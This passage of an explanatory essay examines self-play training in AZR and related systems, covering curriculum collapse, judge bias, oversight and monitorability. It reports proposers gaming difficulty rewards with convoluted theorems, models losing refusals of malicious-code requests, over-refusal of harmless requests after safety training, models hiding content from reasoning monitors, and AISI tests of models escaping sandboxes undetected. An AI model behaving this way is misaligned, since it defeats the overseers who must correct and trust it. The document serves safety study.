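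AZR corresponds to the top row of the table, with a gate and true answers for both roles, so *Survive or Collapse* is mostly reassuring about AZR. The test used a different model, only one of AZR's three task types, and a small KL penalty that AZR lacks, but AZR shares the features that mattered most.

AZR's gate can let through programs whose output isn't repeatable. The printed code for the repeatability check calls the function twice in one Python session. Python can order a set of words differently each time it starts, but it keeps the same order within a session, so a program that returns the "first" word in a set could pass the check and give a different answer in a later session. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how often this happened. Their test scores rose, which suggests that it wasn't often enough to cause a collapse. The proposer would also earn nothing from such a program if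 the solver never guessed the right word.

### Stable, but no longer learning

A run can avoid collapse and still stop improving. In Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict gate, the solver learned quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It improved more slowly until about step 440, as it practised on stored problems, and then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool. Loosening the gate didn't help, because most of the proposals left out were the wrong difficulty for the solver. The researchers suggested occasionally adding outside tasks, though the curriculum would then no longer be fully self-made.

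Other self-play systems have run into similar limits. In *R-Zero* (2026), Huang, Yu and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one to write problems and one to solve them, and raised the maths score of Qwen3-4B by 6.49 points. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote that R-Zero's improvement levels off after three rounds and can reverse. They were promoting a competing method, PasoDoble, so they had a reason to emphasise R-Zero's weaknesses. But *R-Diverse* also describes self-play training as often becoming unsustainable after early gains.

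Zhang and colleagues reported that PasoDoble kept improving for hundreds of updates. Its proposer reads passages from a large collection of mathematical text before writing each question. It gets no reward for a question that is too similar to recent ones or that the solver gets right at most 20% of the time. Of the small models they tested, the outside text helped only those with 1.5 billion parameters or more. This is consistent with the idea that a self-made curriculum runs short of new material.

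In Zhao and colleagues' tests on problems resembling the training tasks, AZR's smallest model, the 3B coder, seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving. Those runs ended at 500 steps, so they can't show where the larger models would have levelled off.

### What happens in much longer runs?

The best evidence about long runs comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They chose 3,323 target theorems and measured how many the model could eventually prove. For each unsolved target, a proposer wrote a simpler related theorem for the solver to practise on.

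The proposer's reward was almost the same as AZR's, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each batch also received no reward. In the full method, the researchers multiplied this reward by a score from a third copy of the model, called the Guide. The Guide gave high scores to problems that were clearly stated and relevant to the target.

Without the Guide, after about four million generated responses, the proposer began to get its reward by producing long, convoluted theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a theorem can be difficult just because the solver has to work out which alternative is provable. The solver had more usable practice problems than before, but they helped it less with the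 targets.

Every proof that earned a reward in these runs was correct, because Lean had checked it. This shows that a perfect answer-checker doesn't prevent a curriculum from degenerating. *Survive or Collapse* found that admitting only valid problems can prevent a crash, but that rule would have let in the "or" theorems, because they were valid too.

The degeneration did less damage than one might expect. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their results and estimated that performance would level off at 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advised caution about differences below 1.1 points. Both versions did substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. When the researchers stopped training the proposer, the result was between those of the version without the Guide and ordinary reinforcement learning, because the solver soon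 mastered everything the fixed proposer tended to write.

The version most like AZR did worst. Its proposer worked from a fixed prompt, saw no target theorems, and was rewarded only for difficulty. It wrote plenty of hard problems, but the model proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training without targets can still be useful, since AZR's models improved on outside benchmarks that way. One possible reason for the difference is that the Lean model had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning and had fewer easy gains left.

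Falling entropy caused another kind of failure. With a popular training algorithm called CISPO, the solver became so predictable that it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer got no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning, and self-play brought essentially no benefit over CISPO alone. AZR could fail in the same way if the drop in entropy that Chae and colleagues measured went far enough.

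A standard AZR run is probably too short for these problems to appear. Each step uses at most 384 responses to train the model and 1,536 more to estimate difficulty, so 500 steps produce at most 960,000 responses. The Lean proposer began to decline after about four million. The two systems differ too much to predict from that figure when AZR would degenerate, but AZR's rising diversity over 500 steps is weak evidence of what would happen over 5,000.

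With the Guide, the proposer's theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets throughout. After 6.3 million responses, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did in four attempts at each. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though by then it had generated twice as many responses as the reinforcement learning run. This is more encouraging than the pass@k results for AZR, and suggests that self-play can help a model solve new problems if something keeps the proposed problems relevant to them.

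People were part of this, because Bailey and colleagues chose the targets and wrote the Guide's instructions. They did the writing after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to give flawed problems lower scores. They expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful practice will change as the solver improves.

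Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *Questioning the Questions*, published that October, is about sustaining this kind of training. It cites OCNR, a method that rewards novelty to reduce "iteration-collapse".

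## Can bias build up when a model chooses its tasks or judges its answers?

A curriculum that a model creates for itself can be skewed even if it doesn't collapse. Warnings about bias in AZR could refer to three different problems, and the code executor prevents only one of them.

| Kind of bias | What it could look like | Does the executor stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided choice of problems | The proposer writes thousands of puzzles about lists and almost none about text | No. Every puzzle runs and has a correct answer |
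| Prejudice about people | A puzzle's program ranks job applicants by surname | No. The ranking comes out the same each time |
| A judge that favours certain answers | A long, confident explanation earns more than a short one | Yes. Python checks only whether the answer works |

### Problems that only look different

Within each of AZR's three task types, the proposer decides what to write about. The learnability reward discourages repetition to some extent, because the proposer earns nothing for a kind of puzzle that the solver always gets right.

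R-Zero has a similar safeguard, but its problems still became repetitive. Its proposer earns nothing for a question to which the solver always gives the same answer, and loses reward if the wording overlaps with other questions in the same batch. *R-Diverse* reports that this penalty fell during training, so the questions seemed more varied, but they increasingly tested the same skills (the "diversity illusion" mentioned earlier).

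One of its examples asks for the smallest positive whole number n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5. Two other questions differ only in their divisors, which are 5, 7 and 11 in one and 3, 5 and 7 in the other. The same method finds all three answers, which are 3, 20 and 54. AZR's measure of answer rarity would still count these as varied problems because the answers differ.

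*R-Diverse* measures similarity between methods instead of wording:

1. A code-writing model turns each question into a bare Python function, with generic names such as x and y in place of "apples" or "speed".
2. Another model converts the function into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents a direction. Similar functions should get similar directions.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and lower the more they diverge.

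A puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs becomes x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94. A puzzle about motorcycles and cars with 35 vehicles and 94 wheels produces the same equations, so the two should score as near-duplicates.

The system remembers questions from earlier rounds and penalizes new ones that resemble them:

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

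A question gets a penalty of 0.25 if its similarity is 0.9 to the closest earlier question and 0.35 on average to everything in memory. The reward for difficulty in this system is at most 0.5, so the penalty cancels at least half of it.

The researchers ran R-Zero and R-Diverse for five rounds and had GPT-4o compare new questions with the three most similar earlier ones. The share of new questions it called duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse.

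These percentages are probably too high, because the researchers told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two questions as duplicates if they used the same technique. The memory also grows every round, which makes a match more likely, so we would expect some of R-Zero's rise anyway. The fall under *R-Diverse* is more informative, but its proposer had trained against the same similarity measure used to pick the three earlier questions. This may have made its remaining duplicates harder to find.

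The maths scores support the diagnosis:

| Method | Qwen3-4B maths average | Qwen3-8B maths average |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| AZR | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| *R-Diverse*, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

The 4B model lost almost all its gains from R-Zero. R-Zero takes its answers from majority votes, so wrong answers could have contributed to the decline. But *R-Diverse* also uses majority votes, and its scores kept rising. The 4B model scored 3.0 points lower when R-Diverse ran without its memory of past questions.

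*R-Diverse* includes AZR only as a baseline and doesn't measure the variety of AZR's problems. Measuring it would be fairly easy, because AZR's problems are already programs and wouldn't need the translation step.

### Prejudice about people

AZR starts with a model that has learned prejudices from human writing, and these could appear in its puzzles. For example, the proposer might write a program that takes 20 points off a loan applicant's score if the applicant lives in a certain district. The program would pass the executor's checks, and the solver would earn a reward for applying the deduction correctly. The unrestricted message in an induction task could also contain a stereotype.

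A model can work out the result of an unfair rule without agreeing with it, so a few puzzles with such rules might have no effect on how it treats people. But if prejudice did grow, AZR's rewards would do nothing to discourage it.

We can't tell from Zhao and colleagues' evaluation whether bias grew. They used the nine coding and maths benchmarks and three tests of predicting programs' inputs and outputs, and a model could become more prejudiced without any of these scores changing. Shao and colleagues found that SEAgent became less likely to refuse biased instructions, but that finding is about obedience in a different system.

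To test directly whether bias builds up, researchers could have a model rate pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then compare the rating gap before and after AZR training. They could repeat the test on a copy trained on human-written coding problems to see whether any change came from training on self-generated problems.

### When the solver and the judge share a mistake

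The third kind of bias would become a problem if the model had to judge an agent's actions, the possibility WIRED raised in the excerpt on Slashdot.

Suppose a British user asks an agent to book a flight for 03/04, meaning 3 April. In ten practice attempts, the agent books 4 March seven times and 3 April three times. If the judge also reads the date the American way, it rewards the seven March bookings instead of the three April ones. With AZR's reward scaling, each wrong booking counts as +0.65 and each right one as −1.53, so training makes the mistake more common. Once all ten attempts book the wrong date, training has no correct booking to reinforce.

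A judge that misreads the date only some of the time can still favor the wrong booking. If it misreads the date with probability q, a wrong booking gets an average reward of q and a right one gets 1 − q, so the wrong booking is rewarded more when q is above one half. If the judge is a copy of the agent, it may misread the date about as often as the agent does, which is 70% of the time. If so, self-judging strengthens mistakes that the model makes more than half the time and weakens rarer ones, much as rewarding agreement does.

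A judge's errors do far less damage when they are unrelated to the solver's. If the judge reversed one verdict in ten at random, wrong bookings would receive an average reward of 0.1 and right ones 0.9, so training would still push the agent towards the right date. To show that a judge is safe to train on, we therefore need to know both its overall accuracy and whether its errors match the solver's.

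A judge can also reward the wrong qualities even when it understands the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *G-Zero* that a model can learn to exploit a judge's bias toward certain formatting or long answers, though they cite other research for this and did not measure it themselves. Chen and colleagues list "self-confirming loops" among the characteristic failures of self-improving systems, and say systems that reward themselves end up hacking their own judges.

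### A judge that keeps learning

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the executor with a judge that trains alongside the proposer and the solver. The proposer writes open-ended requests, such as one for a tactful resignation email. The judge scores the solver's answers from 0 to 1, and a higher score gives the solver more reward and the proposer less.

J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing scoring model built on Llama. Its developers trained it on preference data that people and AI curated together, so J-Zero depends on some human judgement even though the paper's title includes "Zero Data".

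If the judge learned from its own verdicts, it could reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues therefore decide which of two answers is better from how the system produced them:

- The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same request, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from solutions to a few smaller subtasks ranks above the solver's answer in one go.

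They compared these labels with the choices of an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, showing it each pair in both orders in case the order affected its choice. Its choices matched 87.9% of the first kind of label in the first round and about 66% later. For the second kind, the match was only 21.1% in the first round and stayed below half until the fourth, before reaching roughly 70% to 80%. Because the judge trained on equal numbers of each kind, only about 55% of its first-round labels matched the outside model's choices, close to the 50% expected by chance.

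Training the judge still seems to have helped. These are the average scores of the Qwen3-4B solver:

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, ten rounds | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came even with a fixed judge, but that version levelled off after about three rounds.

Chu and colleagues also used a benchmark called RM-Bench to measure how easily style misled the judge. The better answer is the more elaborate one in its easy pairs and the less elaborate one in its hard pairs. The original judge was right on 97.4% of easy pairs and 85.1% of hard ones, so style clearly swayed it. After training, it was right on 96.7% and 89.9%, which narrowed the gap from 12.3 points to 6.8.

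This labelling method offers less protection against mistakes that both answers share. The proposer and solver start from the same model, so both may read 03/04 as 4 March when it means 3 April. Comparing their answers would not train the judge to catch this mistake, or a prejudice that appeared in both answers.

### Would a model favour its own answers?

A judge might also prefer an answer simply because it resembles the judge's own writing. J-Zero's main experiments can't show whether this affects training, because the judge came from the Llama family and the solver from the Qwen family. Chu and colleagues suggest that a future version could use one base model for all three roles. The judge and solver would then be much more alike, as in the arrangement WIRED described, and any such preference would directly affect the rewards.

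Judge bias could also affect the final evaluation. After training, the 4B solver's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose from 6.2% to 28.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests judged here by a Qwen model. A bias towards Qwen models is a poor explanation for the rise, because it should have helped the untrained Qwen model too. The solver also improved from 20.8 to 30.4 on a creative writing benchmark judged by Google's Gemma. But different model judges may give higher scores to the same style, so the gains on maths problems with known answers are stronger evidence of real improvement.

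When Chu and colleagues used a small Llama solver instead, its average open-ended score rose only from 17.0 to 17.3. This could reflect a judge's preference for Qwen's style, but the Llama model had already been trained as an assistant and may have had less room to improve.

### Learning without a judge

G-Zero avoids a judge during training. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers once without the hint and once with it. The software then calculates how much less likely the solver's original answer becomes when it sees the hint:

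δ = average of [ln(probability without hint) − ln(probability with hint)]

The average covers every fragment of the original answer. If the hint halves the probability of each fragment, δ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward increases with δ, and the solver is trained to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

Several rules limit the shortcuts that a biased judge might reward. Averaging over fragments keeps long answers from automatically raising δ, and hints longer than about 200 characters reduce the proposer's reward. The software discards pairs in which the hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the original, along with highly repetitive answers. It also keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a very high value may mean the hint revealed the solution.

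But δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, and the hint may make the answer worse. A hint saying that dates always put the month first could turn a correct flight booking into a wrong one, and the proposer would still earn a reward. Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a simplified version of their method, but it depends on the hinted answers usually being better than the unhinted ones.

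Avoiding the judge has so far brought only small measured gains. In the G-Zero team's tests, the average over seven scores rose after two rounds from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama assistant model. Chu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, ran G-Zero on Qwen3-4B for comparison, and the model's open-ended average rose from 9.6 to 10.9.

Prejudice is also a more practical concern in G-Zero than in AZR because of G-Zero's subject matter. In one round, requests for advice made up 30% of its training pairs and writing tasks another 17%, while maths and code together made up less than 19%. A stereotype could easily affect career advice. The solver benchmarks for G-Zero and J-Zero include no dedicated test for prejudice, so higher scores on them don't show that the advice became fairer.

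A program can still check answers in broader tasks if the model writes the program. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have a model build small interactive worlds, such as tool-use tasks, including the code that decides when the agent has succeeded. How well an answer is written doesn't affect that code, but the model could misread a date and write the error into the check, which would then grade answers by the wrong date. AZR avoids this particular problem because the correct answer to a puzzle is whatever its program returns. The *SPADE* team warns that self-play without outside material tends to amplify a model's errors, so they give the model documents from a large pretraining collection to work from. These documents can supply facts the model lacks, but they can also introduce their writers' prejudices.

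## How can people oversee a system that writes its own curriculum?

Zhao and colleagues wrote that their method "still necessitates oversight", but they did not say who should oversee it, what to look at, or when to stop a run.

AZR is easy to oversee in some ways. Every problem that passes the checks stays in the buffer as a short Python program that a person can read and run, and a developer can pause training at any step. The main obstacle is time. A standard run produces 192 proposals a step, or 96,000 in 500 steps. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

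The researchers suggested some future work that would make oversight harder. For example, the model could learn to define the function that turns its raw proposals into valid problems with correct answers. In AZR, people wrote that function, which includes the data gate. A model that learned its own version would influence both which problems it proposes and which ones count as valid.

### Should people constrain the proposer?

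Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a scoring model learns their preferences. In *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* (May 2025), the LessWrong user alapmi argued that this method assumes a fixed environment, in which developers steer the model by shaping its rewards. In AZR, however, the task generator is part of the model.

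Developers can only test a reward on tasks they have thought of. If the tasks are fixed, good results on a large sample are reasonable evidence about the rest. But AZR's proposer can move on to kinds of task that nobody tested, and the system encourages this by giving the proposer no reward for problems the solver always gets right.

alapmi asked whether existing safety proposals would still work. One of them is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. If they wouldn't, developers might need constraints on the proposer itself to keep it "corrigible", or open to human correction. alapmi also posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, where nobody replied.

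One participant on LessWrong thought the issue might be moot. They cited a paper in which training on one or two example questions, repeated for up to 2,000 steps, gave results close to those from training on thousands of examples. If so, developers could avoid most of the oversight problem by using a curriculum short enough to read in a few minutes. But the participant added that automatically choosing tasks for a particular purpose might still produce important abilities.

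Another expected little effect on supervision and control, because current plans mostly treat a model as a black box, regardless of how it learned. They gave the example of having an untrusted model do the supervising and mixing in a small share of honeypots, which are planted test cases. This is a good answer for a finished model in use, but it is less helpful during training, when a developer wants to know whether the next hundred steps will make the model worse.

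One participant worried about how much control AZR has over its own training, and thought the main things left for people to control were a model's sensors and actuators, which connect it to the physical world. AZR's only outside connection is the code executor, which a developer can isolate in a sandbox. Sandboxing limits the damage a program can do during training, but not what the model learns.

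One participant also doubted whether anyone could write the right constraint, saying that "we don't know what we want the AI to do", at least not precisely enough to turn it into code. This is a modest difficulty for AZR, since a rule that the proposer must write harmless Python puzzles is already fairly clear. A rule for a proposer that set tasks in career advice would be much harder to write.

The same participant wasn't satisfied with methods that keep a model close to human behaviour, but recommended reading about them. One was quantilization, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. To apply it to AZR, the software could rank many proposals from an untrained model by reward, then train on a random selection from the top tenth instead of only the best. No kind of proposal could then become more than ten times as common as it was in the untrained model's output. If that model wrote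 a harmful puzzle once in 50,000 proposals, the rate could rise to at most one in 5,000.

### Faults that people found by reading

The best argument for inspecting the curriculum comes from the appendix to the AZR paper, where Zhao and colleagues describe experiments that didn't work. They found several faults in problems whose code ran and whose answers were correct.

Code comments can contain hints, as described earlier, and so can the message in an induction task. The prompt forbids the proposer from putting the program itself in the message, but this rule seems to depend on the model obeying it. A reviewer who looked only at programs and answers would miss whatever else the messages contained.

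The leaks in global variables were more serious. Take this example, which is simpler than a typical AZR program:

```python
target = [3, 4, 5]

def f(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) == sum(target)
```

In an abduction task, the solver gets this code and the output True, and has to find an input that produces that output. The solver can just copy [3, 4, 5] from the first line, and the executor will correctly confirm that the answer works.

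The researchers wrote a procedure to remove variables that could reveal the answer, but they left the variables in after performance on the self-play tasks fell. They thought the proposer might have learned badly because the software changed its programs before calculating its reward. They also argued that a solver still does some useful reasoning when the answer is visible.

I don't think the drop in performance was a strong reason to leave the visible answers in. Removing them makes the tasks harder, so scores on those tasks should fall even if the model is learning just as much. Scores on outside benchmarks would have been a better guide, but the researchers didn't report them for this experiment. Oversight requires more than finding problems, since the researchers noticed this one and chose to tolerate it.

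The third fault was the trivial composite programs mentioned earlier, which just returned an old function's result. The software already rejected any program that didn't use all the old functions selected for it, but the trivial programs passed that check. The researchers pointed out that software could catch them by running both functions and penalizing identical results. This takes little computation, but someone had to read the programs to know the check was needed.

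### How many problems should people read?

People can find common faults with little effort by reading a random sample of the problems. If 1% of problems have a fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the fault affects only one problem in 5,000, the chance is about 6%.

Reading 300 problems every 100 steps would take about 25 hours over a full run, at a minute per problem. This would almost certainly have caught the trivial composite programs, which were common. It would also show whether a fault was becoming more frequent, which a single sample at the end can't do.

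Another model can do some of the checking. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PasoDoble, whose proposer must supply an answer with each maths question because no executor computes it. They sampled 100 question-answer pairs from each of several saved copies of the proposer and had GPT-5 Mini answer the same questions.

PasoDoble trains its solver only on questions that the solver gets right more than 20% of the time but not always. GPT-5 Mini's answer matched the proposer's on 73% of these questions, compared with 31% of the questions below that range. The filter therefore removed many wrong answers, but the two models' answers still differed on about a quarter of the questions that passed. GPT-5 Mini will sometimes have been wrong, so these aren't exact error rates. A stricter filter would remove more wrong answers, but also more hard questions with correct answers.

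People can also influence the curriculum by choosing what the proposer reads. At the checkpoints the researchers examined, 40% to 49% of the PasoDoble proposer's questions came directly from the mathematical passages it was given. But even a curated collection needs checking. A model classified about a third of the passages as "other" rather than as a field of maths, and the researchers read these and found that many were about subjects such as chemistry, physics or programming.

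### What does an untrained proposer cost?

Developers could constrain the system more directly by not training the proposer, so that it can't learn to exploit the reward for difficulty. In AZR, this lowered the 7B base model's overall score from 46.8 to 45.4, mostly because its maths average fell from 38.4 to 36.0. Zhao and colleagues concluded that training the proposer "may not be the most critical factor for now".

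Zhang and colleagues found a loss in all six models they tested:

| Starting model | Trained proposer | Frozen proposer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.10 | 9.11 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.61 | 21.55 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.75 | 24.01 | 2.74 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.27 | 36.05 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.81 | 32.73 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.23 | 46.84 | 4.39 |

For the largest model, the loss was nearly half of the gain from the self-play stage. The researchers give the same explanation as for the Lean system, that the solver soon learns all it can from a fixed proposer.

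However, the two experiments aren't equivalent. PasoDoble uses separate models for the two roles, so freezing the proposer keeps it fixed. AZR uses one model for both. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding its proposals, the latest version of the model still wrote them, so the proposer kept changing as the solver learned. This may be why AZR lost less.

AZR uses the same model to propose and solve problems, which also makes removing the proposer's reward a weaker safeguard. The proposer is no longer rewarded for difficult problems, but its behaviour can still drift as the solver is trained. For example, if the solver becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests, the same change could affect which problems the proposer writes.

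A fully frozen proposer would need its own copy of the model, which takes more memory, but reviewers could test it thoroughly once, before training. They would still have to check the curriculum occasionally, because the examples in the proposer's prompts would change. Using separate models may also improve performance. In Zhang and colleagues' only comparison, which used Qwen3-1.7B, separate models averaged 38.3 and a shared model averaged 35.1.

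A loss of one to four points seems acceptable for a developer worried about the proposer. But competing developers might not accept it, especially if the loss grows with model size, as the 4B result suggests it might.

### Tests that can stop a run

A person who read every problem would still miss some harm, such as a model no longer refusing harmful requests after training on harmless coding tasks. To catch it, developers have to test the model itself, and they should decide beforehand what result would make them stop training.

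Frequent testing is practical, since Shao and colleagues tested their models every ten steps. But the rule for stopping training has to allow for chance. Suppose a model's true safe rate stays at 70%, and each test uses 400 new requests. About 2% of tests will give a result of 65% or lower by chance. With 20 tests in a run, stopping at the first such result would cause a false alarm in more than a quarter of runs. Requiring two low results in a row would reduce this to about 0.5%, but would delay the response by ten steps.

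The choice of test matters more than the exact threshold. The 7B coder model's modest drop on HarmBench might have seemed tolerable to someone who didn't know that the model had almost stopped refusing requests for malicious code. A developer training a coding model should test it on malicious coding requests, but could easily run only a popular general benchmark.

A strict rule could also end training before most of the benefits appear. The assistant models lost most of their refusals in the first 200 steps, while AZR's larger models were still improving after that. Developers could return to the last copy that passed and add some safety examples before continuing, rather than abandon the run.

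### Self-play that trains safety directly

Another option is to include safety in the self-play. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, is named after red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The attacker rewrites requests from an existing dataset, half of them harmful and half harmless. The defender responds, and an outside model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, while the attacker earns reward when the defender makes a mistake. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

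The researchers proved that the defender would respond safely to every prompt if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker could use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. But "safe" means safe according to the judge, and the researchers acknowledged that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

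The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after training. The last model is a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed.

| Model | HarmBench, plain requests | WildJailbreak, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B assistant | 16.3 → 4.4 | 86.4 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B assistant | 5.6 → 1.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B assistant | 16.3 → 4.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 |
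| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 74.7 → 4.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 |

Across the safety tests, the four ordinary assistants improved by an average of 33% to 45% relative to their starting scores. Despite these large gains, nearly half of the disguised requests still succeeded against the 7B model. When another AI system attacked it over several turns of conversation, its failure rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

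The last row is the most relevant to AZR, because it suggests that this training can restore refusals in a model that has almost none. But the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the share it answered fell from 99% to 81% after training.

The method takes 44% to 48% more training time than training the defender alone on fixed attacks. It lowered the ordinary Llama assistant's score on a test of general requests from 24.7 to 21.4, though the Qwen models' scores held steady or rose. People also had to select the 26,000 starting requests and the judge, which are human choices that AZR was designed to avoid.

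*Be Your Own Red Teamer* uses a similar idea, and *GPT-Red* (2026) applies it at a larger scale, training one attacker against several defenders. The attacker kept finding new strategies as the defenders learned to block old ones, and the defenders became more robust on separate tests. Nobody seems to have combined this training with AZR, so it is unclear whether the restored refusals would last through further training on coding puzzles.

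### Can written reasoning serve as a warning?

The researchers discovered the "uh-oh moment" because AZR's models write out their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning is a useful opportunity for safety. It also warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less useful as development methods change, and therefore recommends using it alongside other safeguards.

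Reading AZR's reasoning led to what was probably a false alarm about the Llama model. Researchers used benchmarks to find the real loss of refusals in the Qwen models.

Newer evidence comes from much stronger models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), added that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

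*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. When a model can solve harder problems without writing out its working, people have less to inspect.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models do this without being asked.

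AISI also tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

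These results don't transfer directly to AZR's small models, which probably rely more on writing out their steps. But they are a reason not to assume that today's methods of reading AZR's reasoning would work on a much larger successor.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without written steps. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. AZR uses reinforcement learning on problems the model generates, so a larger version might strengthen this control. The researchers called their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability and didn't study AZR, so their findings are only a reason to test for this effect.

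Alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is safe. Simply penalizing phrases like those in the "uh-oh" passage would be a mistake, because the phrases would probably disappear and developers would then find it harder to tell whether the underlying behaviour had changed.

### Is AZR an early form of runaway self-improvement?

Much of the interest in overseeing AZR comes from a broader fear of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better system, which then builds an even better one. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, some companies use the term for any AI contribution to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously.

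Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the push towards full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He stressed that the process gets faster as AI does more of it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He said that experiments with models improving other models had brought small gains but no big creative leaps.

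Anthropic's figures fit parts of both accounts. The company said its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That is far more than suggesting lines of code, but it isn't full autonomy.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks the uncertainty is a reason to wait. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he described joining a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining very different outcomes, and that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about them.

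He also questioned whether human approval would mean much. Judges may already be reluctant to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, and people might find it even harder to overrule a much more capable system that labels the next step safe. The same concern would apply to a self-made curriculum, because a reviewer who can easily check a puzzle about adding odd numbers might approve an advanced scientific task without really understanding it.

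Conitzer used a simple game to examine why developers might start a process despite its risks. Each of two players gains 1 by starting the process, and each start causes expected damage of r to each player. If r is 0.75, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. If r is 1.5, starting is a bad idea even for a selfish player.

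The answer changes if a second start adds no further risk, for instance if the technology is either disastrous or harmless whoever uses it. With r at 1.5, each developer then does best by doing the same as the other, since holding back prevents no damage once the other has started. Developers therefore mainly need confidence that others will wait. The model leaves out a lot, including how anyone would verify that others were waiting, but it shows why "someone else will do it" can seem persuasive even when everyone would prefer to stop.

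AZR is far more limited than the process that Aguirre and Conitzer fear. Zhao and colleagues used it only to train small models on short puzzles that Python can check, and people controlled the training algorithm throughout.

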